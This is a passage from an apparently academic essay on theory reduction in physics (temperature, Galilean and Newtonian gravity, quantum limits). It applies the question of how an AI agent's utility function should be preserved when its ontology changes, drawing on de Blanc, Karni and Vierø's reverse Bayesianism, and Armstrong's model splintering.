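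Physics has good evidence for the link between temperature and molecular energy. One of the constants in the gas law depends on Avogadro's number, which fixes how many molecules a given amount of gas contains. Physicists have calculated Avogadro's number from the behaviour of heat, from Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid) and from the structure of crystals, and the results agree. So the link is part of a network of results that experiments can check at many points.

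If the law states a fact, temperature and mean kinetic energy might be separate properties that always vary together, or a single property under two descriptions. PhilPapers, a catalogue of philosophical work, credits Lawrence Sklar (1967) with the idea that identities matter to bridge laws. Measurements can't decide between a perfect correlation and an identity, because both predict the same readings. The argument for identity is that it leaves less to explain. We want to know why a barometer falls before every storm, but once we know that the morning star is the evening star, we don't ask why they are always the same size. For gases, the evidence clearly supports a lawlike correlation, but identity is harder to defend because things that aren't gases also have temperatures.

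### The same temperature in gases, radiation and spins

Radiation fills the empty space inside a hot oven. This radiation has a temperature, although it contains no molecules, and how its energy is spread over wavelengths depends on that temperature. At 300 K the energy peaks in the infrared, at a wavelength of about a hundredth of a millimetre, and at 6,000 K it peaks in visible light.

Spins are stranger. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet that, in a magnetic field, can point in one of two directions, one with slightly more energy than the other. In a solid, the temperature of a collection of such spins depends on how many are in each state:

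(number in the upper state) / (number in the lower state) = e^(−D/kT),

where D is the energy difference. In a field of one tesla, D is about 1.86 × 10⁻²³ joules. If a quarter of the spins are in the upper state, the ratio is 1/3 and the temperature is about 1.2 K. If more than half of them are, the formula gives a temperature below zero. Physicists have produced such states since the 1950s, and no average kinetic energy could correspond to them, because kinetic energy is never negative.

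Philosophers say that temperature is multiply realised, meaning that different underlying properties can play the same part in different systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual example is pain, which may occur in both human and octopus brains. Jerry Fodor used multiple realisation to argue against reduction. He thought a bridge law had to link one natural kind, a grouping that figures in scientific laws, to a single other kind. A list such as "mean kinetic energy in gases, or a certain spread of wavelengths in radiation, or a certain ratio of spins" doesn't look like a natural kind.

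One response is to give each type of system its own bridge law, as David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim proposed. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011), in *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction*, object that these local reductions do not together reduce the theory. Their objection has some force here, since the laws of thermodynamics are about temperature in general. Heat passes from a hotter body to a colder one whether they are gases, radiation or spins.

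Rosaler, in *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation*, avoids the problem by requiring less of a reduction. He counts one theory as reducing another if, wherever the other describes real behaviour well, it describes that behaviour at least as accurately. Whether it does so depends partly on how the world behaves, so comparing equations cannot settle this. The reduction can hold even if the descriptions differ for gas, radiation and spins. But Robert Batterman objects that separate descriptions leave the similarity between these systems unexplained. According to Alexander Franklin, Batterman holds that the available explanations of multiple realisation rely on strategies that go against reduction.

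For temperature, at least, statistical mechanics seems to have an explanation. Entropy S measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements are open to a system, and 1/T is the rate at which S rises as we add energy. Two bodies in contact exchange energy until adding a little more to either one would raise its entropy by the same amount, at which point their temperatures are equal. This holds whatever the bodies are made of. Applied to an ideal gas, the definition gives the 3/2 kT of the textbook bridge law. So temperature has a single definition in the reducing theory, though it is more abstract than the motion of molecules.

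Another argument, set out in *Is thermodynamics fundamental?*, is that if thermodynamics is reducible to statistical mechanics and temperature is multiply realised, then reduction must be compatible with multiple realisation. The paper concedes that this argument begs the question against anyone who doubts the reduction.

Multiple realisation is a smaller problem for de Blanc's translation map, φ, because φ can assign the same old state to many new ones. φ needs links of the form "if the molecules are doing this, the temperature is that". Nagel points out that such one-way links are generally not enough to derive the old laws, because they don't let us replace "temperature" with a molecular term wherever it occurs. But they are enough to look up the old utility of a new state, provided that every new state is linked to an old one.

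### Feyerabend's objections and Schaffner's repair

Nagel had treated the reduction of Galileo's law to Newton's theory as free of puzzles. In 1962, Paul Feyerabend argued that even this law can't be deduced from Newton's theory. A falling body's acceleration is constant under Galileo's law, but under Newton's theory it grows as the body approaches the Earth's centre. The difference is about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre, and about 0.3% over ten kilometres. These small differences make Galileo's law false, and, as in Shaffer's argument, true premises can't imply a false law.

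Textbooks avoid this problem by treating the body's height as zero compared with the Earth's radius. Gutschmidt (2014) remarks in *Reduction and the Neighbourhood of Theories* that the result then strictly applies only to bodies lying on the ground, whereas Galileo's law describes falling bodies.

Feyerabend also objected to bridge laws. Like Kuhn, he thought that terms change their meaning between theories, and he included even the terms for what we observe. If so, the terms of rival theories are incommensurable, and no bridge law can equate them. Gutschmidt uses gravity as an example. In Newton's theory, the Sun and a planet attract each other with a force that depends on both their masses. In general relativity, as physicists usually apply it, the planet moves through curved space-time with no force on it, and its own effect on the curvature is neglected. Gutschmidt agrees that we can't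 simply identify the concepts of one theory with those of the other, but thinks we can still compare them.

Nagel replied in 1970 that the extra assumptions of a reduction can include approximations, and he attacked the claim of incommensurability. Kenneth Schaffner had already offered a more thorough repair in 1967. In his model, we derive a corrected version of the old theory. This version must be strongly analogous to the original, predict more accurately in nearly all cases, and show why the original was wrong and why it worked so well.

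For falling bodies, the corrected law gives the acceleration at height h as gR²/(R + h)², where R is the Earth's radius and g is the acceleration at the ground. This law follows from Newton's theory and shows that Galileo's mistake was to leave out height, which made little difference because h is tiny compared with R. Schaffner's favourite case was optics. Arnold Sommerfeld derived slightly altered versions of Augustin Fresnel's laws of reflected and refracted light from Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, and they gave nearly the same predictions as the originals.

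Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend a version of this model that has two steps. The first uses special assumptions to derive a restricted form of the reducing theory, and the second applies the bridge laws to that form to get the corrected old theory. In the gas example, the restricted form is pV = ⅔N⟨E⟩ and the result is the gas law. They argue that the supposed refutations of Nagel either disappear on inspection or are substantive philosophical questions. Whether temperature is identical to molecular energy looks like one of these questions, because the derivation works whether or not they are identical.

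*Confirmation and reduction* (2011), by the same three philosophers, uses probability theory to show that two theories support each other after a reduction. For instance, evidence for molecules from Brownian motion becomes indirect evidence for the laws of heat.

Gutschmidt is more sceptical of corrected theories, which he says exist only to save the idea of reduction as deduction. He thinks we can do without Galileo's law because Newton's theory also explains how bodies fall, and that comparing the equations would not be enough on its own. By this standard, we can't do without much of Newton's theory of gravity, even in principle, because for many of the phenomena it explains, no one has solved Einstein's equations. Gutschmidt calls the two theories neighbours. His standard seems too strict if the solutions are missing only because the mathematics is difficult, but he is right that a resemblance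 between equations doesn't prove that the new theory can explain everything the old one does.

"Strong analogy" is also vague, and Schaffner's model sets no limit on how much a theory can be corrected. In *Against Rigour*, Franklin (2026) argues that philosophers of physics would do better with informal standards for reduction, because the search for exact ones has distracted them from their original questions.

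### What reduction is for

Thomas Nickles argued in 1973 that the word "reduction" covers two relationships. In an explanatory reduction, one theory explains another and brings the other's subject under its own laws, as electromagnetism did with optics. The other kind, which William Wimsatt later called successional reduction, connects a new theory to the one it replaces, as special relativity is connected to Newton's mechanics. It guides physicists while they build the new theory and gives them a reason to accept it. The two kinds run in opposite directions, since philosophers say that optics reduces to electromagnetism, the deeper theory, while physicists say that relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics at low speeds.

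Karen Crowther, in *What is the point of reduction in science?*, thinks philosophers have neglected reduction between successive theories and exaggerated how much it differs from reduction between levels. Physicists looking for a theory of quantum gravity want both kinds, since the new theory should replace general relativity and also explain it from a deeper level. They have so little experimental evidence that checking whether a theory recovers general relativity is one of the few tests they can apply.

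Crowther argues that the basic function of reduction is to establish that the successful parts of the old theory are derivable in principle from the new one. Most philosophers assume that its function is to explain, but she treats explanation as one of many benefits. Wimsatt lists some of the others. Similarities between the two theories allow evidence for the old one to support the new one, and show where the old one is still safe to use. Differences suggest new experiments and can explain results that had puzzled followers of the old theory.

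Crowther also distinguishes a weak and a strong form of reduction. Weak reduction requires only that the new theory can reproduce the old theory's successful results, within an acceptable error. Strong reduction requires that it can do so because the successful parts of the old theory can be derived from the new theory. She finds that most uses of reduction need nothing stronger than the weak form, which also seems to be all physicists need in practice when they develop a new theory.

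However, the weak form alone gives us little reason to keep trusting the old theory in cases no one has checked. Two unrelated theories could agree on every known result by luck. A derivation shows why they agree, and therefore where they should keep agreeing. An agent that only keeps a list of its old values has something like weak reduction.

Weak reduction also allows a new theory to discard the old theory's concepts. In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed that one theory reduces another if it explains all the same observations, and more, from fewer assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this condition fits the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen and of caloric by energy, cases in which chemists and physicists gave up the old substance.

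Temperature is at the other end of the range from caloric. Statistical mechanics explained temperature, and physicists kept the word and nearly all the laws that contained it. Nagel makes the same point about headaches. If physiology one day explains exactly when they occur, that won't show that they are illusions. Newton's gravitational force is in between, since engineers use it every day although general relativity has no such force. John Bickle proposed placing reductions on a scale from smooth to bumpy, according to how much the new theory has to correct the old one.

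You can't always tell whether a theory's terms will survive from how much its laws need correcting. Suppose we mix a litre of water at 80 °C with a litre at 20 °C. In the caloric theory, a fixed quantity of caloric, a heat fluid, spreads evenly through the water, and the mixture settles at 50 °C. In the modern theory, the cold water gains the energy that the hot water loses, and the mixture still settles at 50 °C. The calculation survived almost unchanged even though caloric doesn't exist.

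## Can the same requirement be stated consistently for a utility function?

A physicist who gives up the caloric theory can still check that the mixed water settles at 50 °C. To apply the same test to an agent's values, we have to say which features of them the new theory must preserve. The exact form of value correspondence requires the old and new utility functions to agree state by state. The averaged form lets an old state divide into new ones with different values, as long as their average equals the old value. The limit form requires agreement only as conditions approach those in which the old theory worked.

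Since a utility function has no natural zero or unit, the most that any of these forms can require is that

U_new = a × U_old + b,

where a is positive and both constants are the same for every state. Suppose an agent gives a warm bedroom 10 and a warm kitchen 6. If it doubled the values of everything in the kitchen and left the bedroom alone, it would rank outcomes within each room as before, but it would now heat the kitchen first.

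This freedom matters when the new theory contains better outcomes than the old one. An agent might always assign 0 to its worst outcome and 100 to its best. If it discovers an outcome ten times as far above the worst as its old best, all the old values are divided by ten, but the agent's old preferences stay the same. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below use the old zero and unit.

### Agreement state by state

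The exact form uses de Blanc's translation map φ, which takes each new state to an old one. It requires

U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s))

for every new state s in the old theory's domain of validity. If φ gives a probability distribution over old states, s gets the expected old utility. De Blanc defines the new utility function by this equation, so the agreement is automatic and all the difficulty lies in finding φ.

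De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two ontologies, not on the names of their states. If the structures are nearly the same, φ should nearly match the states one to one. His method applies to models with finitely many states, in which the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent observes something. A good φ allows either model to stand in for the other. For example, the agent should be able to translate its situation into the old model, work out the effect of an action there, translate the answer back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. His program searches for φ, together with a map in the other direction, by trying to minimize the total error in such predictions.

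He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end with the corresponding old end, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divided the middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1, every other position gets 0, and the agent still goes to the right-hand end.

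De Blanc thinks this is the natural answer, though he allows that the agent might stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it thought. The agent's eyesight probably helps produce this answer, because a map that predicts what the agent will see has to match the ends. If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four positions, the same φ would give the fourth of the five positions a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The 0.5 comes entirely from the ambiguity of the match, and there is no reason to think the agent would be half satisfied there.

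De Blanc's program chooses φ without using the utility function. This keeps the agent from picking a translation that makes its goal easy to achieve, but it also means the agent can't care about any difference that φ ignores. If φ maps both a dry warm room and a humid warm room to the old state "warm room", the agent has to value them equally.

### Two old states that prove to be one

The exact form can also be impossible to satisfy. In classical mechanics, swapping electron A on the left with electron B on the right produces a different state. Quantum mechanics treats electrons as indistinguishable and has only one state for both arrangements. Suppose an agent with a classical ontology assigned utility 10 to the first arrangement and 4 to the second. To agree with its old utility function, the new one would have to assign both 10 and 4 to the single quantum state.

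Choosing a different zero or unit doesn't help. The new state's utility would have to equal both 10a + b and 4a + b, which is possible only if a is zero, and then the agent would be indifferent between everything. De Blanc's φ could map the new state to each old one with probability ½, which gives it a definite utility of 7, but that matches neither old value. The mapping also can't preserve the old preference between the two states, since they are now one state and an agent can't prefer a state to itself.

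So the two utility functions can agree state by state only if old states with different values correspond to different new states. We could meet this condition by defining more strictly where the old theory was adequate. No experiment had distinguished the two arrangements of electrons, so the evidence for classical mechanics never supported that distinction, and the requirement doesn't cover a value that depended on it. The agent can still care about which electron came from the lamp on the left, as long as the two electrons stay far enough apart for it to track them.

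This makes the requirement consistent again, but the agent no longer has to keep a preference it may have held strongly. Physicists made a similar concession when they stopped requiring new theories to preserve the ether.

### Agreement on average

Many discoveries divide an old state instead of merging two. An agent that has only ever thought about temperature may learn that air contains water vapour, and find that it likes dry warmth better than humid warmth. The exact form would forbid this preference. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory of 1965 offers a rule that allows it. Jeffrey gives a value to any proposition the agent considers possible, such as "the room is warm", and calculates it from the different ways in which the proposition could be true:

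Value of p = sum of (value of pᵢ × probability of pᵢ given p),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are those ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they don't have to be ultimate outcomes, because each of them can divide further. Leonard Savage's theory of 1954 is less accommodating, since it requires every outcome to be specific in all the ways that matter to the agent. In Savage's terms, an agent that discovers it cares about humidity has learned that "warm room" was never a proper outcome.

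Suppose "warm room" had a utility of 10 in the old ontology. In the new one, a dry warm room is worth 12 and a humid one 6, and two thirds of warm rooms are dry. The average is

12 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 8 + 2 = 10,

so the averaged form is satisfied. But if dry and humid rooms are equally probable, the average falls to 9. The agent may then act differently. If a cool room is worth 9.5, it prefers a warm room as long as the probability of dry air is above 7/12, and a cool one below that. Someone watching might think its values had changed, although 12, 6 and 9.5 have stayed the same and only the weather is different.

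The requirement therefore has to specify the probabilities at which the average must equal the old value. It can't cover every probability, because the average would then have to be 10 both when dry air was certain and when humid air was certain. That would make both kinds of room worth 10, which is the exact form again.

One option is to use the probabilities the agent has when it adopts the new ontology, but these may depend on accidents. Two agents with the same old values might learn about humidity on different days, one when the odds are two to one and the other when they are even. The first could settle on 12 and 6, while the second would need something like 13 and 7 to get an average of 10. The weather on one day would then make them disagree permanently about humid rooms. It seems better to use the proportion of dry and humid rooms in the conditions where the old goal worked well,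 if it is known.

Even then, the averaged form doesn't preserve every old choice. Suppose the agent can warm the room with an electric heater, which leaves the air dry nine times out of ten, or with a paraffin heater, which gives off water vapour and leaves the air dry only one time in three. Both used to produce a warm room worth 10. If running the electric heater also used up 1 unit of utility, the old agent chose paraffin. With the new values, the electric heater gives 11.4 − 1 = 10.4 and the paraffin heater gives 8, so the agent switches. Jeffrey's rule is meant to work like this, because the probabilities it uses depend on what the agent does. But someone who wanted the new agent to keep all the old choices, even between heaters, would have to go back to the exact form.

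An average also lies between the highest and lowest values being averaged, so the requirement rules out some discoveries an agent should be able to take seriously. For example, the agent might learn about carbon monoxide and decide that a warm room with a leaky stove is worth 3 and one with a sound stove is worth 8, because even a sound stove carries some risk. No set of probabilities makes these average 10. A defender of the requirement could answer that a theory without carbon monoxide was never adequate for choosing stoves. That seems right, but then a theory's adequacy depends on what the agent cares about as well as on how accurately the theory predicted temperatures.

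The averaged form can sometimes be satisfied when old states turn out to overlap, even if the exact form cannot. Suppose a host values dinner with a friend at 10 and dinner with a tax inspector at 4, assuming that nobody is both. He then learns that half his friends are inspectors and half the inspectors he meets are friends. The exact form would require dinner with a friend who is an inspector to be worth both 10 and 4. Under the averaged form, he could value that dinner at 7, dinner with any other friend at 13, and dinner with any other inspector at 1, which keeps the averages at 10 for friends and 4 for inspectors. But if all his friends were inspectors and all the inspectors were friends, both averages would be taken over the same dinners, so they could not be 10 and 4.

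Jeffrey's theory also complicates what it means for two utility functions to agree. The mathematician Ethan Bolker gave conditions under which a utility function and a set of probabilities can represent an agent's preferences in this theory. But unless the preferences are unbounded, they leave more open than the choice of zero and unit for the utilities. In the warm room, for example, we could change dry air's value from 12 to 11.6 and its probability from 2/3 to 5/6, and give humid air a value of 2 and a probability of 1/6. The average is still 10, and the order is still dry, warm, humid. The same transformation preserves the order however finely we divide the two cases.

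The gaps between the numbers have changed, so changing the zero or unit would not turn one function into the other. Two utility functions could therefore fail our test and still express the same preferences, if they are paired with different probabilities. James Joyce proposes adding conditions on the agent's beliefs that fix the probabilities, which leaves only the usual choice of zero and unit. A test of value correspondence should therefore compare the old and new values at the same stated probabilities.

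### Agreement in a limit

The limit form suits changes in which the old theory was never exactly right. It uses a quantity ε that measures how far conditions are from those of the old theory, such as v²/c² for a moving body. As ε goes to zero, the expected utility of each option the old theory could describe should approach its value under the old theory. An agent that values kinetic energy passes this test easily, since Einstein's formula approaches Newton's at low speeds.

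Quantum mechanics is harder because some of its limits are singular. The standard example is a particle moving back and forth between two hard walls a distance L apart. In classical mechanics, its speed is constant, so at a random moment it is equally likely to be anywhere between the walls. Its probability density is therefore 1/L, and the chance of finding it in the first quarter of that distance is ¼.

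In quantum mechanics, the particle's states of definite energy have numbers n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state n, the density at a distance x from the left wall is (2/L) sin²(nπx/L), a row of n equal humps that touch zero between them. Adding up the density over the first quarter gives

chance of first quarter = 1/4 − sin(nπ/2)/(2nπ).

The sine is never larger than 1, so the second term shrinks as n grows. But the density at the midpoint is 2/L when n is odd and 0 when n is even. Here ε is 1/n. The table compares the two quantities with the chance of finding the particle in the middle 1% of the box.

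| n | Chance of first quarter | Chance of middle 1% | Density at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.0200 | 2/L |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.264 | 0.0198 | 2/L |
| 101 | 0.248 | 0.0099 | 2/L |
| 102 | 0.250 | 0.0102 | 0 |
| Classical | 0.250 | 0.0100 | 1/L |

The humps get narrower as n increases, but not lower. *Exact classical emergence from high-energy quantum superpositions* (2026) describes a density with more and more fine structure, whose average over any interval wider than the humps approaches 1/L. *Exact classical limit of the quantum bouncer* (2022) finds the same for a particle bouncing on a floor under gravity. Local averages of the quantum and classical densities approach each other, but the quantum density doesn't converge to the classical one point by point.

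Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if the particle is found in the first quarter of the box and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.91 at n = 1 and 2.48 at n = 101, and it approaches the classical value of 2.5 as n increases. A utility function over regions therefore has a classical limit. Now suppose its utility is the density at the exact midpoint, multiplied by L. Classically this is 1. In quantum mechanics it alternates between 2 and 0 as n increases, so it has no limit and is never close to the classical value.

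This second agent cares about a feature of the quantum state, not about where anyone will find the particle. A prize for finding the particle at exactly the midpoint would be worth nothing in either theory, because the chance of finding it at any single point is zero. Practical goals are much more like the first agent's, since they concern regions that someone could check.

The wider the region, the sooner the agreement begins. At n = 11, the chance of finding the particle in the first quarter is within 6% of the classical figure, but the chance for the middle strip is nearly double the classical figure. *Probabilistic Parallels in the Classical Limit of Quantum Mechanical Models* (2024) makes the general point that distinguishing positions more finely requires a larger n to reach the classical result, and perfect resolution would require an infinite one. An agent's domain of validity therefore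 depends on how finely its values distinguish positions. Classical mechanics might be safe for one agent but not for another, even if both use the same theory on the same box.

The limit form eventually recovers each definite preference, but not indifference. Suppose the agent chooses between the bet on the first quarter and a sure prize worth 2.45. Classically it takes the bet. In quantum mechanics it takes the prize at n = 1, but from n = 30 upwards it always takes the bet. If the prize is worth exactly 2.5, the classical agent is indifferent. The quantum agent takes the prize at n = 101, is indifferent at 102, and takes the bet at 103, and this pattern keeps repeating. Failing to recover indifference seems acceptable, since the difference in value between the bet and the prize becomes as small as we like as n grows.

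We also have to specify which old situation a new one should approach. A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of energy states that interfere with each other. *Exact classical emergence from high-energy quantum superpositions* notes that several authors regard interference that persists at large n as a challenge to the correspondence principle. For example, in an equal mixture of states n and n + 1, the chance of finding the particle in the first quarter swings between about 0.025 and 0.475, however large n is.

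This would look like a failure if we compared it with the classical ¼, which is the answer when we don't know where the particle started. If we have some idea where it started, the classical chance also rises and falls as the particle travels back and forth. The limit form therefore depends on a translation, as the exact form does, and a poor match between old and new situations can make a sound utility function look inconsistent.

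### Preferences when awareness grows

In a formal version of this problem that doesn't depend on physics, economists ask how someone's choices should change when she becomes aware of a possibility she had never considered. Her set of possibilities grows, instead of shrinking as it does in ordinary Bayesian learning. The best-known answer is in Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013).

In their model, a state specifies which consequence would result from each act the person could choose, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence, such as the continent Columbus didn't expect, raises the number from four to nine. Discovering a third act instead, such as producing energy by nuclear fission, splits each of the four original states in two, giving eight.

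Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and add axioms to connect her old and new preferences. Under one axiom, which they call invariant risk preferences, she ranks lotteries over the old consequences exactly as she did before. Another applies when she discovers new consequences. If two acts have the same results in all the new states, she ranks them by their results in the old states, in the same order as before.

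From these axioms they prove that her new utility function agrees with the old one on every lottery over old consequences, up to a choice of zero and unit. They also prove that the probabilities of the old states stay in the same ratios, a property they call reverse Bayesianism. Suppose Columbus had thought he would reach India with probability 0.6, turn back with probability 0.3 and sink with probability 0.1. If he then became aware of a possible new continent and gave it a probability of 0.5, the other probabilities would fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

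The theorem doesn't determine how probable the new continent should be. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities a person starts with either.

The part about utility is the exact form of value correspondence, and the proof shows that it is consistent with the usual axioms of rational choice. This result is modest, because the assumption of invariant risk preferences already contains it. The model also assumes that the old consequences still exist after the discovery. That is true for Columbus's crew, who still knew what drowning was, but not for de Blanc's agent, which has no list of unchanged consequences to rank because atoms have disappeared from its ontology.

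The warm room example doesn't fit this model either. A person in the model can gain new consequences, but an old consequence never splits into a better and a worse version. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that make some old states impossible, which is a little closer to what happens when a scientific theory is overturned.

### Objections to reverse Bayesianism

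Philosophers have mostly attacked the rule about probabilities. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) mainly objects that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. It would be reasonable to become less confident of an affair relative to friendship, but reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio of their probabilities to stay the same.

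The problem also arises when a discovery only divides the old possibilities more finely. For example, you might be wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that its language could be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

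A defender could say that you first become aware of the new possibility and keep the old ratios, and then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this two-step account as artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that you could have learned from. They conclude that becoming aware of something can change how you understand all your old possibilities, so there is no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't. They still accept the rule for pairs of possibilities that the discovery has no bearing on.

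These examples don't show that utilities should change. If a thriller is worth 10 to you and a comedy 4, the evening is worth 7 at even odds and 8.5 once you think a thriller is three times as likely. You may now go out when you would have stayed at home, even though you value each kind of film as before. But the diagnosis may apply to values too. If learning how difficult the language is can change how you understand "thriller", it might also change what a thriller is worth to you. The averaged form allows for that change, but invariant risk preferences do not.

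Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, raises a different problem, about descriptions that used to be equivalent. You are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, who as far as you know is the only tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each have probability ½. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If both probabilities had to keep their old ratio to the landlord's, they would have to stay equal, and the probability that the other tenant is singing would be zero.

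The natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, perhaps at 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises to 0.6.

In another case, you believe that a fair coin has a lion on its tails side, so "tails" and "lion" both have a probability of ½. You then realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on that side instead. The structure is the same as before, with heads in the landlord's place, lion in Bob's and Stonehenge in the other tenant's. But this time it would be absurd to keep heads and lion equal, because tails would then have a probability above ½. Heads and tails should stay equal, and the probability of Stonehenge should come from lion. Mahtani argues that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism could get both cases right, because they have the same form but need different answers.

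Her explanation is that you had attitudes to the new possibilities before you were aware of them. If you had often stayed in the flat and heard nothing about another tenant, you would be astonished to meet one, whereas on a first visit you might be only mildly surprised. A description of your conscious beliefs leaves out this difference.

The coin example raises the same problem for utility functions. Suppose a gambler has bet on tails and a collector likes to see lions. While both believe that the tails side always shows a lion, they can share a utility function that gives 10 to the state "tails, lion" and 0 to heads. When they learn that the tails side can also show Stonehenge, a map that takes "tails, Stonehenge" to the old tails state gives it a utility of 10. That is right for the gambler but wrong for the collector, even though they started with the same utility function. The exact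 form of the requirement is consistent for either of them once someone has chosen the map, but it doesn't determine which map to choose.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar conclusion from Mahtani's cases. He separates the change in awareness from the assignment of probabilities that follows it, and argues that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can state a rule for assigning the probabilities. For values, this would mean working out what has become of the old states before asking whether the new utility function agrees with the old one.

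## Does agreement with the old values settle what to want in new cases?

Suppose an agent values total mass. In Newton's mechanics, the mass of two bodies is the sum of their separate masses, so the agent wants as much matter as it can get and doesn't care how fast the matter moves. When it adopts relativity, it finds two quantities that could replace the old one. The first is the sum of the rest masses, meaning the mass each body has when it isn't moving. The second is the mass of the whole system, which is its total energy divided by c², measured in the frame where its total momentum is zero. This mass includes the energy of the parts' motion.

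If two 1 kg bodies approach each other at 300 metres per second each, their rest masses add up to 2 kg, and the mass of the system is about 10⁻¹² kg greater. At 0.6c each, the rest masses still add up to 2 kg, but the mass of the system is 2.5 kg.

The sum of rest masses and the mass of the system both satisfy value correspondence, because at low speeds they agree with Newton's total more closely than any balance could detect. But they lead to different choices if we offer the agent either the two bodies moving at 0.6c or a heap of gravel weighing 2.2 kg. An agent that values the sum of rest masses takes the gravel, while one that values the mass of the system takes the moving bodies. Only the second agent values speed for its own sake, which gives it a reason to accelerate things. (The energy must come from outside the system, because the mass of an isolated system never changes.) The first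 agent might accelerate the bodies too, but only to crash them together, because if they stuck, the lump would have a rest mass of 2.5 kg.

Any weighted average of the two quantities also matches the old total at low speeds. So infinitely many candidates for the agent's new utility function fit its old preferences equally well.

### Armstrong's refactoring and splintering

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a general way to describe such cases. He writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the model uses, such as mass and velocity. E is the set of environments in which the model is valid. For Newton's mechanics, these are the conditions where relativistic and quantum effects make little difference. Q gives the probability of some features given others, as the gas law gives the pressure from the volume, temperature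 and amount of gas.

A new model M\* refines M if it covers every environment that M covered and predicts at least as well there. Armstrong connects the two models with a map q, which takes some of the new environments (the set E\*₀) to their old counterparts. For example, van der Waals's gas law adds the volume of the molecules to F, and q drops it. Armstrong's q resembles de Blanc's translation map φ, but φ must give every new state an old counterpart, while q can leave some new environments, such as those with very fast bodies, without one.

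Armstrong speaks of a reward function where this discussion has used a utility function. He calls a new reward function R\* a refactoring of the old one, R, if

R\*(e) = R(q(e))

for every environment e in E\*₀. This is the exact form of value correspondence, applied only to the old domain. Outside that domain, R\* can take any value at all. If the new model allows more than one natural refactoring, and they disagree by more than we are willing to tolerate, it has splintered the reward. One of Armstrong's examples is total rest mass, which he thinks special relativity splinters.

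His main example concerns red cubes, which are smooth and dark at night, and blue eggs, which are furry and glow. An agent that used to notice only colour and texture has the goal of counting red objects. Its new model adds shape and glow. In all the objects it has seen, the four features go together, so it can reproduce its old count with

R\* = w₁(red) + w₂(smooth) + w₃(cube) + w₄(dark),

where each bracket is 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights add up to 1. Some weights can even be negative. The last column of the table uses −1 for red, ½ for smooth, 1 for cube and ½ for dark.

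| Object | Colour only | Shape only | Equal weights | Negative weight on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, smooth, dark cube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, furry, glowing egg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furry, dark cube | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Red, furry, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

As long as the world contains only the first two kinds of object, all these reward functions agree and the agent doesn't have to choose between them. New features therefore don't always splinter a reward. The functions can disagree when an object has some of the usual features but not others. If a furry red cube turns up among a billion smooth red cubes, an agent that counts red things will count one more than an agent that counts smooth things.

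The order in which the agent learns can hide this ambiguity. Suppose it has noticed only colour, in a place where all red things are cubes, and then moves to a place where colour and shape vary independently. It naturally keeps counting red things. If it later notices shape, it has no obvious reason to change what it counts. But if it had gone straight from its first model to the last, it would have found that its original goal fitted cubes just as well as red things. Armstrong concludes that an agent should check each new model against its original training rather than its latest version of the goal.

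### Exceptions and "grue"

Adding an exception, like changing the weights, can produce a rival reward function. The agent could count every red object except that one furry cube and still agree with the old count on all the old objects. Armstrong compares such exceptions to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead us to expect different colours for emeralds examined later.

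If exceptions like this are allowed, almost any change splinters every goal, even adding an exact copy of a familiar object or waiting a few more seconds. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, roughly those we can state simply in terms of the new features. He admits that this definition relies on vague terms. Which refactorings count as natural also depends on how the model describes the world. For example, a rule that changes at ordinary room temperature is simpler to state if the model records how far a room is from that temperature than if it records the temperature itself.

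In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Daniel Filan presses Armstrong on this problem with the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. One way to extend this preference is to keep wanting a high balance. Another is to want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, a growing record of transactions, reaches a certain length. Armstrong replies that we should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at one, just as scientists ignore grue.

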